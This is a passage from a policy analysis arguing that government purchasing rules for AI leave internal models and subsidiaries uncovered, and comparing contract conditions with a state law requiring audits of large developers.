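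Internal models are a bigger gap. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, so the company relies heavily on its own AI internally. A developer could sell the government last year's certified model while its staff used a far more capable one with weaker controls. It could also sell through a subsidiary and argue that the rule covers only that subsidiary's products.

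The contract can close part of this gap by defining the developer to include its whole corporate group and by requiring a check of the entire framework, including internal models. But this works only while the developer wants the contract, and federal courts may resist conditions that go far beyond what the agency is buying. A law like Illinois's avoids both weaknesses because it requires large developers to have an audit whether or not they sell to government. Where such a law exists, a purchasing rule is most useful for requiring a deeper check. Elsewhere, the rule would cover only developers that want government business, so a company with something to hide could avoid the check by not selling to government.
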